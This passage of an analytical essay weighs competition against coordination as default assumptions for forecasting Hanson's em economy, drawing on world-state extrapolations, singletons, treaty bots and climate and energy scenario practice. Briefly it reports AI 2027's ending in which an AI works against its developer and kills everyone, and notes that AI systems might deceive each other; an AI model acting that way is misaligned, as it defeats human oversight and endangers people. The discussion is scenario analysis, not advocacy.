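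Jebari and Adler argue that such a system would probably take centuries rather than millennia, if it comes at all. They cite new institutions such as the International Criminal Court, and the growth of trade from about 25 percent of world GDP in 1972 to about 63 percent in 2022. But trade measures how much countries deal with each other, not how much authority they have given up. The European powers traded heavily with one another before going to war in 1914.

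### Counting down to one

Other scholars extrapolate from the historical record. In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimates that the world had about half a million independent political units in 1500 BC, most of them single villages. By 2005 it had 193. He calls the trend almost irresistible and says its ultimate end would clearly be political unification.

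Carneiro attributes the trend to war in places that people cannot easily leave. In the Amazon forest, a defeated village could move and plant manioc somewhere else. In the river valleys of coastal Peru, with desert on both sides, the losers had to stay and submit. Villages there merged into chiefdoms and chiefdoms into states. He finds the same pattern in the Nile valley, in Mesopotamia and in Hawaii. If he is right, competition produced the larger units. A defeated country today also has nowhere to go, but Hanson's space colonists could move away as the Amazon villagers did.

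Carneiro's numbers don't give a precise date. Suppose the number of states has fallen by a constant percentage each year and will continue to do so. The time left until there is one state is then:

t = T × ln(N) / ln(N₀/N)

Here N₀ is the number of units at the start, N is the number now, and T is the time elapsed. The table shows the formula's results for three published starting points, with N = 193 each time.

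| Source of the starting point | Units at the start | Start date | One state by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendt, 2003 | 600,000 | 1000 BC | AD 3970 |
| Carneiro, 2005 | 500,000 | 1500 BC | AD 4350 |
| Wendt, 2015 | 600,000 | 5,000 years ago | AD 5290 |

Wendt uses the same figure of 600,000 units in both works, but the dates he gives for it are about 2,000 years apart. This difference alone moves the projected date of a world state by 1,300 years. The choice of curve matters even more. A straight line through Carneiro's two figures falls by about 143 units a year, so it would have reached a single world state in 2006. A curve fitted only to the period since 1945 would never reach one, because the number of states has risen since then.

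Counting every state equally also gives Tuvalu as much weight as China. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) instead uses an "effective number", which political scientists developed for counting parties. The standard formula is 1/Σs², where s is each state's share of the total. If one state held half the world's people and ten others held 5 percent each, there would be eleven states but an effective number of about 3.6.

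Taagepera and Nemčok find that the effective number of states has fallen exponentially over 5,000 years, whether they measure states by area or by population. If the trend continues, the number would reach one around the year 3700 by area and around 5000 by population. A combined estimate, which also uses the size of the largest state, gives 4600. They also find that the effective number by population tends to be the square root of the number by area. If that held exactly, both would reach one in the same year, since the square root of one is one. The 1,300-year gap between them shows how imprecise the projected date is. Taagepera and Nemčok warn that projections are not predictions, and that the number and size of states have often changed dramatically within a single century.

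In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) use data on 289 archaeological traditions, rather than counts of states, to measure how politically integrated societies have been over the past 12,000 years. Integration follows a quadratic curve, which they extend to conclude that a world state will probably have appeared by AD 5000.

The forecasts vary because they use different measures, starting dates and curves. The earliest dates are guesses rather than results from fitted curves. Wendt guesses 100 to 200 years, and *The Birth of the Global Nation*, an essay in Time, bets that every state will recognise a single global authority within a hundred years. Carneiro, who knew the data well, told an interviewer that a world state would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands". A world state in 4350 would come far too late to license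 Hanson's ems, which could arrive within about a century.

Every extrapolation also assumes that whatever reduced the number of states will continue to do so. Carneiro says that societies never give up sovereignty voluntarily, and that conquest caused at least part of the reduction. Nuclear weapons make conquering a great power very dangerous, so they may have stopped the process that produced the trend, even though Wendt expects them to push states together. Graber (2015) suggests that voluntary federation has replaced conquest, with the League of Nations and the United Nations as its first products. He finds a strong statistical relationship between federation and population density, but he has only eleven data points, one per decade, and two quantities that change steadily over a century will usually look related. Members of the United Nations also gave up far less sovereignty than a conquered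 kingdom did.

### Singletons and how to make one

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. This agency could prevent rivals from arising and control the main features of its territory. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an AI system, or even a set of global norms with effective enforcement. Unlike Wendt's world state, a singleton can exist even if no one considers it legitimate.

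One actor might gain such a lead that nobody could resist it. As Assadi notes, the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of the world economy to about 15 percent. A similar jump could take a country the size of China or the United States from 15 percent to perhaps 95 percent. Its economy would have to grow about 108-fold relative to the rest of the world's, which would take almost 160 years at 3 percent a year if the rest of the world stagnated.

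The same jump would be much faster under Hanson's own growth forecast. If the em economy doubles every month, the first country with ems could make the jump in less than seven months while the others stood still. A competitive em world therefore requires the technology to spread within months, or several countries to develop it at almost the same time. Hanson could reply that em firms would spread the gains by selling and investing abroad, but a government that understood how large a lead it could gain might not let them.

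A richer country can't necessarily conquer a poorer one. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. A smaller economic lead might be enough for conquest if only one country learned to stop nuclear missiles.

States could also reach a coordination regime by agreement if they could trust each other's claims and promises. Rivals sometimes fight because neither can prove its strength without revealing information the other could exploit. The United States, for example, might have trouble proving that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without revealing how to destroy them. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else, might someday help. Reliable lie detectors could show whether a leader intended to carry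 out a threat.

Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to go further by showing each other their code and rewriting themselves so that they cannot break a promise. Assadi doubts this. If such systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about each other from their code than we learn about a person from a brain scan, and technology may make deception easier as much as it makes inspection easier.

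Promises are also easier to trust when breaking them is expensive. Jon Hovi and his colleagues propose that countries joining an environmental treaty deposit large sums, which they lose if they cheat. Suppose a state would gain $1 billion from secretly running extra ems, and inspectors had a 20 percent chance of catching it. It would have a financial reason to comply if its deposit were larger than $5 billion, the gain divided by the chance of detection. But no deposit would deter a state that expected the hidden ems to give it permanent military dominance.

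For such cases, Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggest "treaty bots", machines that rivals build together to enforce an agreement on all of them. A treaty bot that no party could switch off would be close to a singleton with authority over one practice. It could cap em copying and leave everything else to competition. The builders would first have to make sure that none of them had hidden a flaw in it. The winning entry in the Underhanded C Contest, a warhead-verification program with a hidden flaw, shows how hard that could be.

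Agreement would also be easier if people had less to gain from conflict. Ben Garfinkel argues that as people get richer, the value to them of each extra dollar they could take from a neighbour falls enough to make conflict less attractive. This might help states agree on a cap before ems arrive. But once free copying had pushed wages close to subsistence, most ems would be too poor for the argument to apply.

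### Hanson's global elite

Coordination may not require treaties or new technology. Since the end of the Cold War, governments, activists and experts in different countries have increasingly joined the same policy discussions, and national rules have become more alike. Assadi's example is human cloning, which very different countries regulate in similar ways. Hanson discusses this trend in two Overcoming Bias posts, *The World Forager Elite* (2020) and *The Coming World Ruling Class* (2021). In Assadi's summary of the argument, national elites are merging into a single global elite, which might over time become a kind of world government.

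Hanson fears this outcome and is the best-known user of the competition assumption, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain why he sees coordination, though people sometimes exaggerate the dangers they fear. His view doesn't contradict *The Age of Em*, whose forecast is conditional on weak regulation, but if he is right, that condition is less likely to hold. If the world's regulators come to share one opinion about copying minds, they might restrict it everywhere without negotiating a cap.

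How far this would go depends on what a country gives up by conforming. An official who wants the respect of colleagues abroad can support a ban on human cloning at almost no cost to the economy, but banning em copying could mean giving up an economy that doubles every month. Existing international institutions have little power to make countries conform. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it thinks is building a bomb, but it can't send troops. A global elite could restrain em copying only if its members valued each other's approval more than the profits, or gained the power to punish countries that allowed it.

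### One history, two defaults

The main objection to all these forecasts is Assadi's point that no state has ever ruled the whole world. He compares this with biology, where single cells gave rise to animals and some animals formed colonies and packs, but no organism has ever included all the others. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* also emphasises that large states have repeatedly broken up, and describes a cycle of rise and fall alongside the long-term growth.

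The same history supports opposite defaults because forecasters can extend different features of it. The number of states has fallen from half a million to 193, and a forecaster who extends that trend expects it to reach one. A second forecaster notes that there has never been a world state and expects that to continue. Wendt argues in his 2015 talk that the second forecaster must explain why consolidation would stop, perhaps with two states balancing each other forever, which he finds implausible. But a merger of the last two states would differ from all earlier ones, because each would know it had no other power to appeal to if it lost, and both would probably have nuclear weapons.

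The record of failure is also less informative than its length suggests. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If every possible annual rate is equally likely at the outset, and n years have passed without a world state, the chance of one within the next m years is:

m / (n + m + 1)

After 5,000 years without a world government, the chance of one forming in the next century is about 2 percent. Assadi, citing Bostrom, argues against extrapolating from the distant past, because for most of that time messages and armies moved too slowly for anyone to govern the world. If the count starts in 1945, when the relevant technology arguably existed, it covers only 81 years and the chance rises to about 55 percent. The two figures differ only because they count different years as real attempts, and neither is a serious forecast.

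Most extrapolations of the trend towards larger states put unification thousands of years away. For the next century, then, both the trend and the record of many states imply that several states will still exist when ems might arrive. The case for coordination by then has to rest on something faster, such as Wendt's pressures, a decisive lead, better verification or Hanson's elite.

However, the continued existence of many states doesn't establish a competition regime. Assadi mentions the successful campaign to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Countries carried out that campaign without a world government. CFCs were much easier to give up than ems would be, but a forecaster who expects unrestrained em copying because there is no world state still has to explain why a similar agreement would fail.

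## The case for no default: reporting results under each regime

A modeller who cannot settle which regime is more likely can work out what follows under competition and under coordination, and state separately how probable each regime is. Neither regime is then the baseline, and both probabilities need evidence. This also makes it easier to see what a critic disputes. One critic may reject the wages that Hanson derives from free copying, while another may accept that derivation but expect a global elite to forbid copying.

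Hanson took a step in this direction. *Book Review* quotes his estimate that his analysis will usefully inform 30 percent of future situations given his key assumptions, and 10 percent overall. Together, these figures imply something about how likely the assumptions are.

### What the 30 and 10 percent imply

Write A for the key assumptions and U for the analysis being useful. Then:

P(U) = P(U | A) × P(A) + P(U | not A) × P(not A)

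If the analysis is useless whenever the assumptions fail, the last term is zero, so 0.10 = 0.30 × P(A), and the assumptions together have a probability of about one third. Any chance that the analysis is useful when the assumptions fail lowers this probability, and a 5 percent chance lowers it to one fifth.

This calculation treats Hanson's minimums as exact values. If the true values were 30 and 20 percent, it would give two thirds. One third is therefore only a rough reading of his numbers, and he never states it.

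It is also not the probability of competition, because the assumptions include ems. According to Hanson's chapter summaries, the book also assumes that nobody can usefully redesign ems beyond a limited set of tweaks, and that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive. If the key assumptions cover all this and the regime too, then:

1/3 = P(ems as described) × P(competition, given such ems)

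A reader who gives ems a probability of 50 percent gets 67 percent for competition, and one who gives them 90 percent gets 37 percent. Anyone who gives them less than one third gets a probability above 100 percent and has to reject one of the starting figures. But the summaries list competitive, low-regulation markets separately, as an example of a simplifying choice, so Hanson may not have counted the regime among his key assumptions. In that case, the chance of strong regulation is partly why even the conditional figure is as low as 30 percent.

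Hanson has been vaguer elsewhere. In a grant proposal published by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, he planned to study a world dominated by AI software in which "no one actor dominates" its creation or use. He wrote that this would cover "a non-trivial fraction of interesting cases". He states the condition clearly but gives no number for the fraction, so readers can't use it to weight his results.

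Robin Hanson's advice to other forecasters fits the no-default position quite well. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that futurists should explore scenarios roughly in proportion to how likely they are, with some extra attention to those with extreme consequences. If forecasters followed this rule and thought competition and coordination equally likely, they would collectively write about as much on one as on the other, though a single author could still spend a whole book on competition.

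### Combining the branches

To isolate the regime, assume that ems have arrived and ask how likely some result is, such as wages near subsistence. If every possible world falls under one regime or the other, then:

P(result) = P(result | competition) × P(competition) + P(result | coordination) × P(coordination)

Suppose, for illustration, that subsistence wages have a probability of 0.7 under competition and 0.1 under coordination. The first figure is below 1 because the economic argument could be wrong even if nobody restricts copying. The second is above 0 because an authority might set its cap on copying so high that wages fall anyway. *Book Review* gives a reason to be cautious about arguments like the economic one. In 1900 the engineer John Watkins predicted that English would drop the letters C, X and Q, and Alexander sees the same reasoning in Hanson's expectation that competition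 will push people towards the best institutions.

If competition has a probability of 0.6, the total is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 46 percent. If competition has a probability of 0.3, the total is 28 percent. The total exceeds 50 percent only when the probability of competition is above about two thirds.

Competition, with a probability of 0.6, is the more likely regime, and subsistence wages are likely under it, but their overall probability is still below one half. A forecaster who adopts competition as the baseline because it is more probable, and then reports the probable result under that baseline, will wrongly conclude that subsistence wages are likely. The error grows with every further assumption treated the same way.

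The gap between the two conditional probabilities, here 0.6, measures how much the regime matters. Raising the probability of competition by 10 percentage points adds 6 points to the total probability. If the conditional probabilities were 0.5 and 0.4, the same change would add only 1 point, and the modeller could discuss the regime in a footnote.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Conditional Trees*, use a related test to decide which questions a forecast should branch on. They interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 forecasters with excellent records, and collected 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views about AI risk. They then estimated how much information each answer would give about whether AI will cause human extinction.

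A simpler measure, squared error, is enough for the wage example. It is the square of the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the result happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 46 percent has an expected squared error of 0.248. Learning the regime first, and then saying 70 or 10 percent, would cut this by about a third, to 0.162. If the two conditional probabilities were 50 and 40 percent instead, learning the regime would cut the error by only about 1 percent.

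The coordination branch often needs to be divided further, because "coordination" covers many possible rules. The 0.1 in the example could be an average over two of them. Perhaps there is a 75 percent chance of a tight cap, under which subsistence wages never occur, and a 25 percent chance of a loose one, under which they occur 40 percent of the time. The average is enough to compute the total, but it would be a poor guide for a legislature choosing between the two caps.

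### Results that hold under both regimes

Reporting by regime also shows which conclusions depend on politics. Hanson does not sort his results this way, but his chapter summaries usually give enough of the reasoning for someone else to do it. The table compares free copying with a strict, well-enforced cap.

| Hanson's result | What it rests on | Under a strict cap |
|---|---|---|
| An em's running cost is roughly proportional to its speed | Computer hardware | Holds |
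| Ems running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 km of each other to meet well in virtual reality | Signal delays and reaction times | Holds |
| Retirement at a slow speed is very cheap | Running cost | Holds |
| Most wages are close to the cost of hardware | Free copying | Fails |
| The economy doubles every few weeks | Factories that make workers as fast as machines | Fails if the cap covers most jobs |
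| Ems work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day | Low wages and selection for hard workers | Doubtful |

Some results, such as the 15 km limit, don't depend on politics. A person takes roughly a tenth of a second to react, so an em running a thousand times faster takes a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 km in that time, enough to go 15 km and back. No treaty would change this, though a cap would mean fewer such ems trying to meet.

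The growth forecast also depends on the competition assumption, though this is less obvious because the forecast may look like a claim about technology. It requires the number of workers to grow along with the number of machines, and a cap on workers prevents that. Someone who rejects the competition assumption therefore has to give up the monthly doublings as well as the low wages.

### How climate and energy modellers do it

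Climate researchers have used branching scenarios for decades. The scenarios behind the last round of international climate reports paired five social storylines, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, with different levels of warming pressure from greenhouse gases and other causes. In the label SSP5-8.5, the 5 is the storyline of fossil-fuelled development and the 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. The other storylines are sustainability, a middle road, regional rivalry and inequality. Hausfather (2026) explains in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that the storylines include assumptions about the potential for international cooperation as well as population, technology and growth. The regional rivalry storyline is therefore fairly close to a competition regime.

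Modelling society and emissions separately saves computing time. A climate model's output depends on emissions and land use, whatever the politics behind them, and many different societies could produce similar emissions. Researchers can therefore run the model once and combine the output with several social storylines. Hausfather reports that when modelling teams designed the newest high-emissions scenario, regional rivalry and fossil-fuelled development gave similar emissions. The teams chose rivalry because adapting would be harder in a fragmented world, which makes the scenario more useful for studying severe risks. An em modeller could likewise work out the hardware costs once and then combine them with different rules on copying.

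*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven new scenarios. Earlier sets included "baseline" worlds with no climate policy, but this one does not. The medium scenario freezes policies as they stood in 2025, the high one assumes that governments roll them back, and others assume that governments strengthen them, either soon or later. Hausfather estimates warming by 2100 at 3.3°C for the high scenario, 2.9°C for the medium and 1.6°C for the lowest.

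Each of these estimates has a range. Hausfather puts warming in the medium scenario between 2.2°C and 3.9°C, a range about four times as wide as the gap between the central estimates for the medium and high scenarios. Which of these two policies governments follow matters less here than how sensitive the climate is. Em modellers may find something similar for some results, but they would miss it if they gave only one number per branch.

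The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, also presents several scenarios in its annual World Energy Outlook. In the IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), its chief energy economist, Tim Gould, explains the two that project forward from present conditions. The Current Policies Scenario includes only measures already in law. The Stated Policies Scenario adds plans that governments have announced but not yet enacted, where the agency judges them realistic. A third main scenario works backwards from net-zero emissions in 2050.

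In Japan, for example, new cars used 5 litres of fuel per 100 km in 2016 and reach about 4 litres in 2030 in both the current-policies and stated-policies scenarios. Under current policies they then stay at 4 litres, because the fuel standard continues but nobody tightens it. Under stated policies they improve to about 3 litres by 2050.

The two scenarios differ in more than policy. The IEA also assumes that new technologies face higher barriers in the Current Policies Scenario, such as inadequate grids and shortages of finance. A reader who compares the scenarios' results can't tell how much of the difference comes from government decisions. An em modeller would create the same problem by combining competition with cheap scanning and coordination with expensive scanning. To measure the effect of the regime, the modeller has to hold everything else fixed.

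Even the choice of branches can be political. The IEA dropped the Current Policies Scenario in 2020 and restored it in 2025. Gould says it was worth revisiting because the pandemic and the global energy crisis had passed. Carbon Brief's *IEA*, on the 2025 edition, says the return followed pressure from the Trump administration. The November 2026 edition keeps the same three main scenarios. In Carbon Brief's *IEA* article on that edition, Evans (2026) says the Current Policies Scenario in effect assumes that every government abandons its announced plans. This is the "special effort" problem again, since legislatures normally add new policies.

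The outlooks clearly show which results their scenarios share. In IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), energy demand rises until 2050 under both current and stated policies, while the paths for fossil fuels differ. According to Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025), electricity demand grows by around 40 percent by 2035 in both of these scenarios and by over 50 percent in the net-zero scenario. Renewables grow faster than any other major energy source in every scenario.

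Sometimes only the direction of a result is the same in every scenario. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) compares scenarios from several organisations and finds that coal power declines by 2050 in all of them. The decline ranges from 21 percent, in the IEA's current-policies scenario, to a complete phase-out. A coal company could safely plan for lower demand, but it would need a view on policy to decide whether to close a fifth of its mines or all of them.

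AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, separates its branches less cleanly. Its two endings share one story until the leading American AI company finds signs that its best system is working against it. In the "race" ending, the company continues, with a Chinese rival close behind, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it stops to build a system it can understand and trust. One speaker in Reboot's *the future is constructed not predicted* points out that the happier ending also has pro-democracy protests defeating the Chinese Communist Party, and a world government that the United States controls in practice. Another complains that the two endings reduce the future to "very extreme binaries".

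The two extreme endings can help show readers what is at stake, but they differ in both how the company behaves and whether the technical work succeeds. They leave out the cases where rivals agree to slow down but researchers still fail to make the system safe, and where everyone races but the system turns out to be harmless. Four endings would have covered all the combinations and shown how much of the difference comes from the slowdown, which a government considering one would want to know.

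### When readers take one branch for the forecast

The most practical objection to conditional reporting is that readers ignore the conditions. This happened in climate research with RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions published in 2011 and the predecessor of SSP5-8.5. Its designers meant it as a worst case, but many people called it "business as usual" and took it for the expected result of doing nothing.

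Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, disputed the claim that business as usual would probably bring only about 3°C of warming. Writers drawing on past international reports had usually cited 3 to 5°C. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, defended RCP8.5 as "neither problematic nor misleading".

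Part of the trouble is that "business as usual" can mean different things. The IEA's Gould notes that where new technologies are already spreading quickly, it would mean that they keep spreading, perhaps faster. Someone else may use it to mean a world in which the laws stay as they are. The rival defaults in forecasts about world government differ in much the same way.

The dispute returned in 2026, when Van Vuuren and colleagues called emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 implausible, citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent trends. President Trump responded with a post saying that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026, *On the death of RCP8.5*). McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) reply in *Factcheck* that the committee had made no such admission. But opponents of climate policy were not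 the only source of confusion. Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "a reasonable criticism" to say that people had too often read the scenario as business as usual.

Treating a branch as a forecast also distorts later judgements about progress. Hausfather calculates that the warming expected under today's policies is roughly 1.7°C below that in SSP5-8.5, but he attributes only about 0.7°C of this to real progress on emissions. The rest of the gap exists because the high scenario was never very likely. Someone who had taken SSP5-8.5 for a forecast would now credit climate policy and clean technology with more than twice what they achieved. Similarly, if people treated *The Age of Em* as the expected future, a later government could claim undeserved credit for keeping wages above the level in the book, even though they were never likely to fall that far.

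Energy scenarios have a milder version of the problem. Dourian reports for the Arab Gulf States Institute that the most discussed scenario in the IEA's 2025 outlook was the one in which demand for oil and gas rises well into mid-century. The IEA had said repeatedly that none of its scenarios was a forecast.

Such disclaimers are easy to overlook beside a vivid scenario. Alexander says that Hanson isn't explicitly overconfident, given his percentages, but finds the level of detail strange, including two pages on what swear words the far future might use. Hanson wanted this detail because he hoped the book would read more like a history text or a business casebook than like science fiction. Someone who reads several hundred pages about one world, and a sentence or two about the chance that it never exists, will probably end up believing in it more than Hanson does.

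This is more a reason to present the branches carefully than to return to one default, since readers can mistake a single baseline for a forecast even more easily. Plain names help, such as "high" and "medium" in the new climate scenarios, which describe their emissions. But Van Vuuren and colleagues still felt they had to warn that the medium scenario is not the most likely one. A stronger remedy is to print the regime's probability beside each important result, so that anyone who quotes the 70 percent chance of subsistence wages also sees the 60 percent chance of competition.

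### Branches without probabilities

Many scenario authors refuse to assign probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues give none because they say estimating them requires methods and subjective judgements that researchers don't widely share. They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning its likelihood is not negligible.

An author who reports results under each regime risks committing to very little. Someone who publishes one book on em wages under competition and another under coordination will have a book that applies whichever regime arises. Each book's claim could still be wrong, since wages might stay high even with free copying. But only the claim whose condition comes true can be tested, and the author hasn't said which one that will be.

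The climate modellers make rough probability judgements in words, so readers must guess the numbers. When the modellers removed SSP5-8.5, they were judging that its probability had become too small to justify including it. They also designed the high scenario to be as high as plausible, so they expect people to find it less likely than the middle scenarios.

A better argument for leaving the numbers out is that different people know different things. An economist may be well placed to say what free copying does to wages but have no special insight into whether governments will allow it. Van Vuuren and colleagues explicitly leave the question of likelihood to other researchers. This works only if someone takes up the question and the people who use the scenarios wait for the answer.

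An author who won't estimate the chance of competition can at least say how high it would have to be. Let a be the probability of the result under competition and b its probability under coordination, with a larger than b. The total then exceeds a threshold t when:

P(competition) > (t − b) / (a − b)

With a = 0.7, b = 0.1 and t = 0.5, this gives the threshold of two thirds found earlier. The author commits to a and b, and readers can compare the threshold with their own view of politics.

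In some cases the threshold settles a practical question without an estimate of how likely each regime is. At the costs assumed earlier, the finance ministry should prepare for a collapse in wages whenever the chance of one exceeds 5 percent. In the invented case that chance is at least 10 percent, even if coordination is certain, so the ministry should prepare regardless of which regime its advisers expect. The advisers would have to agree on the 10 percent chance of a collapse under coordination, though. One who put it at 1 percent would need to estimate how likely competition is, and would favor preparing only if that chance exceeded about 6 percent.

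### When the outcome changes the regime

The hardest objection to answer is that the regime may depend on the outcome. If wages collapse, people who depend on them will demand protection, and a government that had allowed free copying may cap it. The formula remains true, but "competition" no longer has a clear meaning in it, because a world that begins with free copying and ends with a cap fits neither branch.

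The modeller can fix this by dating the regime. Suppose competition has a 60 percent chance of prevailing when ems arrive. If it does, falling wages have a 40 percent chance of provoking an effective cap before they reach subsistence. Keep the earlier conditional probabilities, 0.7 without a cap and 0.1 with one. The chance of subsistence wages after a competitive start is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 46 percent, and the overall chance is:

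0.6 × 0.46 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.316

Accounting for a possible backlash lowers the forecast from 46 percent to about 32 percent. A full estimate also needs to include the chance that a cap would collapse once copying became profitable enough, which would push the figure back up.

Some of Hanson's own results affect how likely a backlash is to succeed. His economy doubles every few weeks, so wages might bottom out before a legislature of ordinary humans could act. But he also expects ems to make strong central government more feasible, since leaders could run faster than the people they govern. Police could create short-lived copies of themselves to search private records, report only the violations they found, and then end. That would make it easier to find hidden ems without giving officials everyone's secrets. The book assumes weak regulation of copying, but it also describes technology that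 could strengthen enforcement.

Climate modellers face the same feedback loop and mostly leave it out on purpose. Van Vuuren and colleagues assume that climate change does no damage to the societies in their scenarios, because other researchers will use the results to calculate that damage. They acknowledge that this matters most for the high-emissions scenarios, where the damage would be greatest. A world 3°C warmer might grow more slowly, and so emit less, or its voters might demand stricter policy. The high-emissions scenarios are therefore plausible only if climate change does no damage, an assumption that their own warming would make false.

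They do allow for a change of course. In one scenario, emissions follow the high path until the second half of the century, and then governments cut them so fast that carbon dioxide reaches net zero by 2100. Similarly, the IEA's 2026 outlook adds a separate "case" to its main scenarios, exploring how governments' response to the Hormuz energy crisis could make oil and gas decline more steeply.

The climate version also shows why a late change needs its own branch. Hausfather estimates 2.8°C of warming for the high path with its late reversal, 3.3°C without the reversal, and 1.8°C in the low scenario, where governments act early. Warming with the late reversal is therefore still closer to the high outcome than to the low one. A late cap on copying could have a similar weakness, because it would stop new ems from entering the labour market but leave existing ones competing for work.

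## Does one defector suffice to restore competition?

A cap on em copying could fail because a single country stays outside it, even if nearly every other country joins. Hanson's confidence in low wages depends partly on the weakest-link argument, which generalizes this possibility into a rule that one defector is enough to restore competition.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) gives a classic version of this argument, in which uploads who spend part of their time on humour, love and art compete with uploads who do nothing but work. A country could use taxes and subsidies to protect the first group at home. But if this lowered its output, "evolutionary selection would simply reemerge at a higher level", because countries that cared only about output would outgrow it. The protective country would become marginal or drop its policy, and it might do the latter before any rival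 had overtaken it, because it could foresee being outgrown. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

Applied to ems, the argument has four premises:

1. Someone defects. At least one actor copies ems freely although the others have agreed or chosen not to.
2. The defector gains, even after any penalties the others impose.
3. The gain compounds, so the defector keeps growing faster than the others.
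4. The others must copy the practice or lose influence, because they can neither stop the defector nor protect themselves from it.

A defector can gain without the others following. A small tax haven may profit from its neighbours' higher taxes for decades, but it never becomes powerful enough to force them to cut their own.

Bostrom is certain that some people alive today would upload, make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He sees no ethical way to remove such people from the population, so he looks for ways to change the incentives. Changing incentives also weakens the argument that one defector is enough to restore competition among ems. In the earlier example, a licensed em lawyer earns $5,000 a year and an unlicensed copy costs about $200. If the countries with the cap charged a duty of $4,800 on each year of imported em work, the defector's lawyers would have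 no price advantage there. The defector could still use them at home, so the duty would reduce its gain but not eliminate it.

### Dykes, prisoners and honest mistakes

The term "weakest link" comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. Economists usually assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two other rules:

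weakest-link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ)

best-shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ)

Here X is the amount everyone gets and each x is one person's contribution. Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link is a low-lying island where each resident builds the dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the lowest dyke determines how well everyone is protected.

People who contribute voluntarily tend to provide too little of a public good, but Hirshleifer found that the shortfall is considerably smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the usual one, and larger under the best-shot rule. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the economist Michael Brooks uses a simple game to explain why the weakest-link shortfall is smaller. Two residents can each pay 1 to build a dyke, and each receives 2 if both build. You can't leave the work to your neighbour, because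 the sea would come in on your side, so if your neighbour builds, you gain by building too.

This can fail only if residents doubt that the others will build. With two residents, building is worthwhile if the other is more than 50 percent likely to build. With 20 residents who decide independently, each of the other 19 must be more than about 96 percent likely to build, because a single gap ruins everyone's work.

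A resident who neglects the dyke floods their own land, but a country that copies ems gets richer, especially while the others hold back. Em copying is therefore closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. Hirshleifer's formula may describe how the world's restraint depends on its least restrained member, but it doesn't explain why that member would defect.

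Even that dependence is not automatic. Brooks points out that an islander can build a dyke around their own land. If two residents each own half of a square island, this takes three side lengths of dyke instead of the two needed to guard their half of the coast. The neighbour can then neglect the sea without flooding anyone else. Similarly, a country might bar em-made services to keep its own wages up, though goods would be more expensive. This would work only if the defector couldn't force its way in, which requires some of the defensive advantage that Assadi describes.

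The best-shot rule fits invention better than copying. If one team learns to scan brains and publishes how, everyone has the method, no matter how restrained the other teams were.

People can also defect without being selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actors who all want what is best for everyone but misjudge it by random amounts. If a step is harmful, and each of N actors has a probability p of mistakenly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

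P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead, and the temperature falls by almost 1°C.

Suppose free em copying is harmful, and the harm equals one standard deviation of the error in governments' estimates of its value. Each government then has a 16 percent chance of judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one will is about half with four governments and 97 percent with 20. A government that allows copying might sincerely believe billions of em lives are worth creating. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such a government should discount its own optimism, because it would be acting alone only if all the others had judged differently. That advice could restrain an honest government but not one that copies for profit.

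Their formula describes whether anyone defects, and the prisoner's dilemma describes the usual motive. The weakest-link formula applies only if the defector's advantage eventually overwhelms everyone else. One country's aerosols cool the whole planet quickly, but its ems affect other countries through trade, military power and example, and those countries may have time to respond.

### How likely is a defection that lasts?

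Suppose 20 actors could copy ems, and each has a 1 percent chance of defecting in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that none defects in 50 years is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004 percent, so restraint looks very unlikely to last.

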